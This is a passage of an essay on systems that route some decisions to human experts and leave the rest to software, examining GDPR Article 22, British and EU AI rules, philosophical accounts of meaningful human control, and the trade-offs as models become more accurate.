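The case closest to deferral concerns Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, its software temporarily blocked drivers it had flagged for possible fraud, which stopped them from earning money through the app. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, partly for telling drivers too little about its automatic decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that even the temporary blocks counted as automated decisions because no human took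 part in them.

If that view survives Uber's appeal, then when a router suspends someone's income until a human can review the case, the suspension already counts as a decision, and the review might come too late to change that. There was no final court ruling by October, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator also found that software had permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and says its fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to a report on Euronext.

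### Decisions with several stages

Two years before the SCHUFA judgment, Binns and Veale (2021) examined in *Is That Your Final Decision?* how Article 22 applies to processes that combine automated and human stages. They identified five complications, all of which can arise with a router.

Suppose an employer gets 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 800 and sends 200 to a manager, who reads them carefully and hires one person. The process as a whole involves a good deal of human work, but no person reviewed the 800 applications that the software rejected. The decision may therefore be "solely" automated for some applicants and not for others. Binns and Veale call this selective automation.

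It is also unclear whether the decision is the software's score, the rejection that follows or the manager's choice. Nor is it clear whether the significance of the effect depends on what the software might do to any applicant or only on what it did to this one.

The other two complications concern the early stages. Software can rule out an outcome before any human gets involved. The manager, for example, cannot hire someone whose application she never sees. A law that focuses on the last step may also distract from earlier steps that matter more. Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

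The SCHUFA judgment partly settles which step counts as the decision, at least when one company produces a score and another relies on it. It does not address how to treat a process in which only some people get a human decision.

### What British law asks of the human

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general ban to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An organisation may now usually make significant decisions by machine alone if it informs the people affected and lets them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

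The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the training and authority to change the result.

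The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks still have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since designers do their work before the software decides a case. An organisation that automates only some of its cases therefore can't turn those into human decisions by auditing a random 1% of them or by having a committee approve the threshold.

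The ICO's guidance also helps determine whether the router itself makes decisions. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. It excludes simple rules that a human has set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A bank that sends every loan above £5,000 to an officer is probably just applying such a rule. A learned router that evaluates each applicant does more, so its choice of route could be a decision. The safeguards would then apply if the choice significantly affected the applicant.

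The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. In November the regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission, said in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that its guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Under the 2024 text of Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

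Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every output. It comes close for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, because two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for credit scoring, which suggests a bank may let software approve loans alone as long as somebody oversees the system.

It is less clear what the overseer must be able to do about those approvals. A loan officer who receives only deferred cases cannot override an approval she never sees. On a strict reading of Article 14, the bank would have to let someone see and reverse the machine-decided cases. On a looser reading, a manager who watches the overall figures and can switch off the software might be enough.

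These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

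According to the commentary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a lender will also have to assess a credit system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. That assessment would be a good time to examine the threshold and who is likely to fall on each side of it.

The three sets of rules ask different things of the router and the human:

| Rules | Router and machine-decided cases | Human who receives deferred cases |
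|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions need a contract, a law or explicit consent as their basis, with safeguards | Must really review the case |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the draft guidance | Significant decisions are usually allowed with safeguards | Must be able to change the result before it takes effect |
| AI Act Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | If assigned to oversee it, must be able to understand and override it |

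None of these provisions specifies what share of cases a human must decide.

### One bank, 10,000 loan applications

In an invented example, a bank's software scores 10,000 loan applications. It approves the 6,000 with the best scores, refuses none, and defers the other 4,000 to loan officers, who refuse 1,500 of them.

The 6,000 approvals are solely automated, and each has a legal effect because it leads to a contract. Article 22 is not limited to harmful effects, so it can apply even when people get the credit they asked for, although the GDPR's own example is an automatic refusal. An approval can still come with a high interest rate. British lawmakers added the word "adverse" to the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), but the general British rules omit it.

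In the EU, the bank therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It could ask applicants for explicit consent. It would have more trouble arguing that automatic approval is necessary for the contract, because it already employs officers who could make the same decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company would not be barred from deciding by machine alone just because a human could make the decision. In August 2026, PPC Land described the law as still in flux.

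The bank could argue that its managers made all 6,000 decisions when they chose the threshold. That argument resembles the permissive reading of Directive 3000.09, under which a commander can exercise judgment by approving a threshold in advance. It fails for civilian decisions under the ICO's draft, because designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement in a particular case.

Whether the 4,000 deferred applications count as human decisions depends on how the officers use the scores. If they refuse 960 of the 1,000 applicants with the lowest scores, that is "almost all", the pattern that persuaded the CJEU in SCHUFA. However, the bank has all the information itself, so the gap in protection that worried the court would not arise in the same way.

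As with the Home Office's visa ratings, a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score influenced anyone. The bank could find out by hiding the score from officers in a random half of these cases. If they refused 96% with the score and 94% without it, the score would make little difference. If they refused only 60% without it, it would be hard to say that they were deciding independently. The CJEU did not require such a test, so a court might still rely on the refusal rate alone.

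Sending someone to an officer might itself be a significant decision. Waiting three days for a loan is probably far less serious than losing one's income, as Uber's drivers did. A ten-week delay to a wedding, which the Home Office could impose on couples under investigation, would be a stronger case. The ICO's draft says that an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision.

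If neither the score nor the routing is an Article 22 decision, the Munich ruling implies that a deferred applicant has no right to learn the logic behind them. The GDPR requires that explanation "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves room for a broader duty but does not clearly create one. If the router keeps sending her for extra scrutiny, she might therefore get a careful human decision each time but never learn why the software singled her out.

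## Whether the human or the router is in control

When a loan application is deferred, a human decides it, but software chose to send it to them. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes systems where a human keeps the final decision from those where "AI drives decisions with selective human intervention". Deferral fits the second description, so by that distinction the AI is in charge.

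### The case that the router decides

The argument has three premises:

1. The router settles which cases a person ever sees.
2. Machine-decided cases are final.
3. The deferral cost, which affects how many cases a person gets, encodes a value judgment.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the router holds the authority and the expert works on whatever is left over.

Almost by definition, the router determines which cases a person sees, except for those that people pull for themselves or auditors pick at random. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if it runs without her but she can step in and change the result. A radiologist is in the loop for every deferred mammogram. For a machine-decided mammogram she is neither, unless the hospital lets her open it and reverse the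 result, which would put her on the loop. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that a radiologist is in the loop for the deferred cases, but not for the screening programme as a whole.

The institution chooses whether machine-decided cases are final. According to Baum and Laux, the important question is whether people review a decision before it takes effect, not how long the review takes. If a hospital held its machine-cleared results for a day and let radiologists look through them, every result would be provisional. A review after the decision takes effect mostly improves future decisions. Making the machine's decisions final is tempting because the arrangement saves labour only if people leave most of its cases alone.

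The deferral cost encodes a value judgment. If an error costs 1 and a human reading costs 0.02, the hospital is treating 50 readings as worth one avoided error, and medical facts alone can't show that this is the right ratio. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes the same point about cut-offs in general. A bank may set its credit model's cut-off to keep out risky borrowers rather than to judge everyone accurately, and the model will then reject some people who would have repaid.

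But this premise also counts against the conclusion. A person or a committee chose the figure of 0.02, and the router only applies it, as a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature someone set. The premises show only that the expert doesn't control the division of cases, which leaves open that someone else does.

### Control through general rules

The reply is that people choose the router's objective, its threshold and the limits on its use, and can change all of them. Institutions often work this way. A legislature sets tax rates without reviewing individual tax returns. The head of an emergency department who lets nurses discharge patients with minor injuries is still in charge, although she never meets most of those patients. A general rule also has advantages over case-by-case judgment, because people can debate it before it affects anyone and it treats similar cases alike.

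Baum and Laux call this kind of control "anticipatory". The person in control judges whether the limits on a system's decisions are adequate, not whether a particular decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux think anticipatory control may remain workable when software acts too fast for anyone to review each step. Its weakness is that it doesn't let anyone intervene in individual cases, so the manager who set the threshold can't help a woman whose cancer falls on the wrong side of it.

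*Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes a favourable view of such arrangements. In its example, highly automated vehicles solve routine problems and remote staff handle the exceptions, which can count as meaningful human control if the work is divided efficiently. That condition is hard to meet, because staff won't be alerted to an exception that the car fails to recognise.

The US Supreme Court is a useful comparison because it chooses most of its own cases. It gets several thousand petitions a year and hears fewer than a hundred. When it turns one down, the lower court's judgment stands, whether or not it was right. Choosing cases is a real power, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft lobbied for the 1925 law that gave the Court most of its freedom to do so. Few people would say the justices have lost control of the Court because they leave most judgments alone.

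However, the justices choose their own cases, with four votes out of nine enough to take one, and other judges have already ruled on the cases they decline. In a deferral system, the expert doesn't choose her cases, and no person has decided the others. A Supreme Court that worked this way would hear appeals from courts without judges, and an office it couldn't overrule would choose which ones. The justices would have full authority over each case they heard but little over the law. The comparison therefore supports the reply only if someone can look at the whole pool of cases and change how the router selects from it.

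### When nobody chose the rule

The reply fails if the threshold is a by-product of training. With joint training, a developer chooses a loss function, and training on the data then determines the share of cases that goes to people. In the test on house numbers by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, three losses gave almost the same accuracy but sent very different shares of cases to the experts. A manager who asked only for the most accurate system would not have chosen any of those shares. She could regain control by setting the coverage first and then asking for the best system at that coverage.

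It also fails if the rule's effect changes without anyone noticing, which can happen even when the number in the contract stays the same. The Transpara update, for example, would have halved the share of detected cancers that got only one reader. Retraining or a new mix of patients can have a similar effect. Baum and Laux count setting a rule in advance as continuing human involvement only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the rule. A choice they can't revisit is just part of the design. By that standard, a hospital that approved a threshold two years ago and has seen no figures since has stopped exercising control, even if the threshold hasn't changed.

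When a vendor sets the threshold, people still control it, but they work for the vendor rather than the hospital. If the vendor treats the threshold as a trade secret, the hospital has to answer to patients for a rule it can't see. This doesn't make the router the authority, but the hospital's doctors and managers can't claim to be in control on the grounds that they set the threshold. To make that claim, they would need a contract that discloses the threshold and lets them change it.

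### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account of when a person controls an automated system is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for human control.

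The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, however much software lies in between. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

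Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. The relevant reasons can belong to a designer or a legislator as well as to the person operating the system. The decision on a mammogram that no radiologist opens can therefore be under meaningful human control, even though the router determines who sees it.

Testing for tracking means asking what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by relying on snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The X-ray model that detects fluid around the lung by relying on the presence of a chest tube has the same fault. A router that lets this model clear patients who have fluid but no tube fails the tracking condition for those patients, however high its average accuracy.

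The same test works for reasons. In the earlier example that weighed missed cancers, false alarms and readings against one another, the router sent the radiologist every woman whose probability of cancer was between 2% and 80%. Suppose the hospital decides that a missed cancer is twice as bad as it had assumed. The lower limit should then fall to 1%. If a manager can enter the new figure and the routing changes that day, the router responds to the hospital's reasons. If the figure is built into the trained model, the routing won't change until someone retrains it.

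A router can't respond to reasons that are missing from its inputs. If it receives only images, it will treat a woman who lost her mother and sister to breast cancer like any other patient. Letting her or her doctor ask for a human reading would fix this, so human-initiated review can help a router meet the tracking condition as well as correct its errors.

The condition doesn't specify how responsive a system has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this depends on the setting, and that people who accept the condition may still disagree about which reasons count. The condition is more useful for identifying particular failures than for certifying that a router is under control.

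The tracing condition is easy to fail when several organisations share the work, because there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon.

Something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose a vendor's engineers know that their scores are unreliable for women with breast implants, but consider patient safety the hospital's job. The medical director accepts that responsibility but has seen only the average accuracy. The radiologist would spot the problem at once if she saw the images, but the router has cleared them without sending them to her. The system fails the condition even if all of these people are conscientious.

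The hospital could fix this by giving one person the error estimates for machine-decided cases and the power to change the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a named decision owner for every case a system sends to a person. The cases that stay with the machine need an owner even more, because nobody else is looking at them.

Experts also have some responsibility for staying in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot's duty to check in advance that the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do, and designers' matching duty to make such checks feasible. A radiologist could likewise ask which mammograms the router doesn't send her, and a vendor that refuses to answer makes it harder for her to do her job responsibly.

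A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage is in control of it and therefore guilty. If commanders lowered Lavender's cut-off because they wanted more targets, as officers told +972 Magazine, they can't blame the software for that choice.

### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that such policies fail in two ways.

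People are bad at overseeing algorithms. When police in London tested live facial recognition, they judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled advice to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Training people or explaining the algorithm's output to them has not reliably solved the problem. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, since an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

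The other failure is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts blame for their errors to the people using them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers.

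Deferral avoids part of the first criticism. Green writes about people who judge a particular output of an algorithm, whereas an expert given a deferred case can decide it afresh. The evidence on overruling is also more mixed than he suggests. German radiologists who recalled women despite a "normal" tag found some extra cancers, though most of those recalls were unnecessary.

The criticism about blame applies fully to deferral. A hospital can honestly reassure patients that a radiologist decides the difficult cases, but this leaves out the cases that the software wrongly classified as easy. The radiologist's mistakes will also be more visible than the software's, because she gets the hard cases and signs her name to them, while the software's confident errors may not be discovered for years.

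Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a justification, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Some uses would be prohibited. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. For a router, a council could vote on the coverage, the threshold and the number of errors to expect on each side of it. This would give the general rule the democratic support that the reply assumes. One vote wouldn't be enough, because thresholds drift. Green also asks agencies to keep monitoring.

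Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that it can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm, but they treat this as a design flaw. In their framework, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight. Oversight also includes the work of people who monitor results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and of compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts. They would judge all oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling the software must not hurt a reviewer's career. This could easily happen if managers rate reviewers by how many cases they complete.

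Green and Gaube and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, because Green's definition of human oversight leaves out much of the work that Gaube and colleagues include. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that people could oversee it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for designing the oversight, but acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand what makes it effective. That uncertainty seems a good reason to put the burden on the agency, at least where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty or income.

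### What happens when the model improves

A router that maximises accuracy can leave the human with nothing to do. In the example with three groups, the best rule deferred only the 100 cases in group C, where the human was right 95% of the time and the model 75%. If a new version of the model reaches 96% on that group and stays the same on the others, the best rule will defer no cases.

The human is as good as before, and removing her raises the number of correct decisions only from 928 in 1,000 under the old arrangement to 929 with the new model alone. Her share of the work depends on whether she is better than the model, not by how much. If the model were right 94% of the time in group C, she would get all 100 cases. With real data the change would be more gradual, because her advantage would vary from case to case. Agarwal and colleagues estimated such a decline for fact-checking with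 a newer model.

A hospital would struggle to tell when a model had become more accurate than a human expert. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 96% accuracy, it would need about 6,700 cases decided by each. With only a few hundred, the router might assign the expert all of a group of cases or none of them because of chance in the test sample.

The gap can also be much larger than one point. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests, taking cost into account. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On American emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians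 scored 47%.

These averages don't strictly rule out deferral, because the physicians may have solved some cases that the system got wrong. If their errors were independent of the system's, this would have happened in about 6% of the difficult cases (36% of the 17% that the system got wrong). A perfect router would send the physicians those cases and raise accuracy to 89%. A real router would have to recognise them beforehand, and would probably find fewer.

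The comparison was a hard one for the physicians. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. The report also says that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in another test, in which an OpenAI model got 67% of emergency diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians. Even a 12-point gap would give a router little reason to defer to physicians unless they were clearly better at some recognisable kind of case.

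Anyone who defends a human role only because it makes decisions more accurate must be ready to give it up when the model improves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) offers a stronger argument, also based on accuracy. It argues that people should accept a reliable AI's answer by default, but that somebody has to notice when there is special reason to doubt it, such as contradictory evidence or a question outside the AI's field. This supports letting a person review any case, but gives little support to a deferral system in which the router alone decides when there is reason for doubt.

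Susienka argues that people who face life in prison, or who lose coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life. In her view, handing the decision to a machine would fail to respect their dignity, however accurate the machine was and even if human experts agreed with the result. She adds that handing it over also diminishes the people who do so, because they stop exercising their own judgment and responsibility.

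This argument is most convincing when the human and the machine are about equally accurate. With a gap like the one in the Microsoft study, even a physician using textbooks and internet searches would get 47 more diagnoses wrong in every 100 than the AI, and many patients would gladly give up some respect to avoid those errors. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

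### Reserving cases for people

An institution that wants to keep people involved for reasons other than accuracy can write that into the rules. This table shows what several rules would cost in the three-group example with the improved model:

| Rule | Cases decided by the human | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise accuracy | 0 | 929 |
| Reserve group C for the human | 100 | 928 |
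| Give the human a random 10% | 100 | About 924 |
| Give the human at least 30%, at the lowest cost in accuracy | 300 | 920 |
| Reserve group B for the human | 200 | 909 |

The simplest of these rules is to reserve a class of decisions for humans. A legislature could require a judge to decide every prison sentence, however accurate the software is. The number of extra errors this causes depends on the class. Group B is twice the size of group C, but reserving it causes 20 times as many extra errors, because the human is much less accurate there. The number also rises as models improve. If the model reached 99% accuracy on group C, reserving that group would cause four extra errors instead of one.

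Green suggests choosing these classes based on how much discretion a decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. An algorithm might settle a pure prediction problem alone if it had passed rigorous tests. Decisions that require balancing conflicting aims for one individual should stay mainly with a person, even if the algorithm predicts well.

A minimum human share is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to count. But a router that meets the minimum with the least loss of accuracy will send people the cases where it hardly matters who decides. To reach 30% in the example, it would send all of group C and 200 cases from group A, most of which are easy. The human would be busy but have little influence. Choosing the cases at random avoids this and also provides an audit, though it loses more accuracy for the same number of cases. With a gap as large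 as the one in the Microsoft study, giving physicians a random 10% of the difficult cases would reduce overall accuracy from 83% to about 78%.

Routing by stakes sends a case to a person when a mistake would be serious. Software agents already partly do this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that stop for approval when an operation is irreversible, involves sensitive data, or has low confidence. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets separate thresholds for confidence and risk, so high confidence alone can't make a risky decision automatic.

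The separate threshold is essential because raising the penalty for serious errors in the ordinary deferral rule works only when the human is more accurate than the model. Suppose she is more accurate by one percentage point and the rule assigns a penalty of 0.02 to using her time. If the penalty for an error is 1, deferring saves 0.01, which doesn't justify using her time. If it is 10, deferring saves 0.10, and she gets the case. But if the model is more accurate by one point, no error penalty will send her the case, and a higher one favors the model more.

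When the model is more accurate than the human expert, routing high-stakes cases to the expert therefore raises the risk of a serious mistake in each of those cases. An institution can justify this if it doubts that the model's test results hold for rare and serious cases, or if it thinks the person affected is owed a human decision. It can also reduce the risk by showing the expert the model's answer, though she may simply adopt it.

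Somebody also has to judge the stakes. If software does this with a learned score, it determines who gets a human decision, and the original argument about the router applies again. A published list of decisions that always go to a person is cruder and will miss some serious cases that nobody thought of. But people can read it, object to it and check whether the institution followed it.
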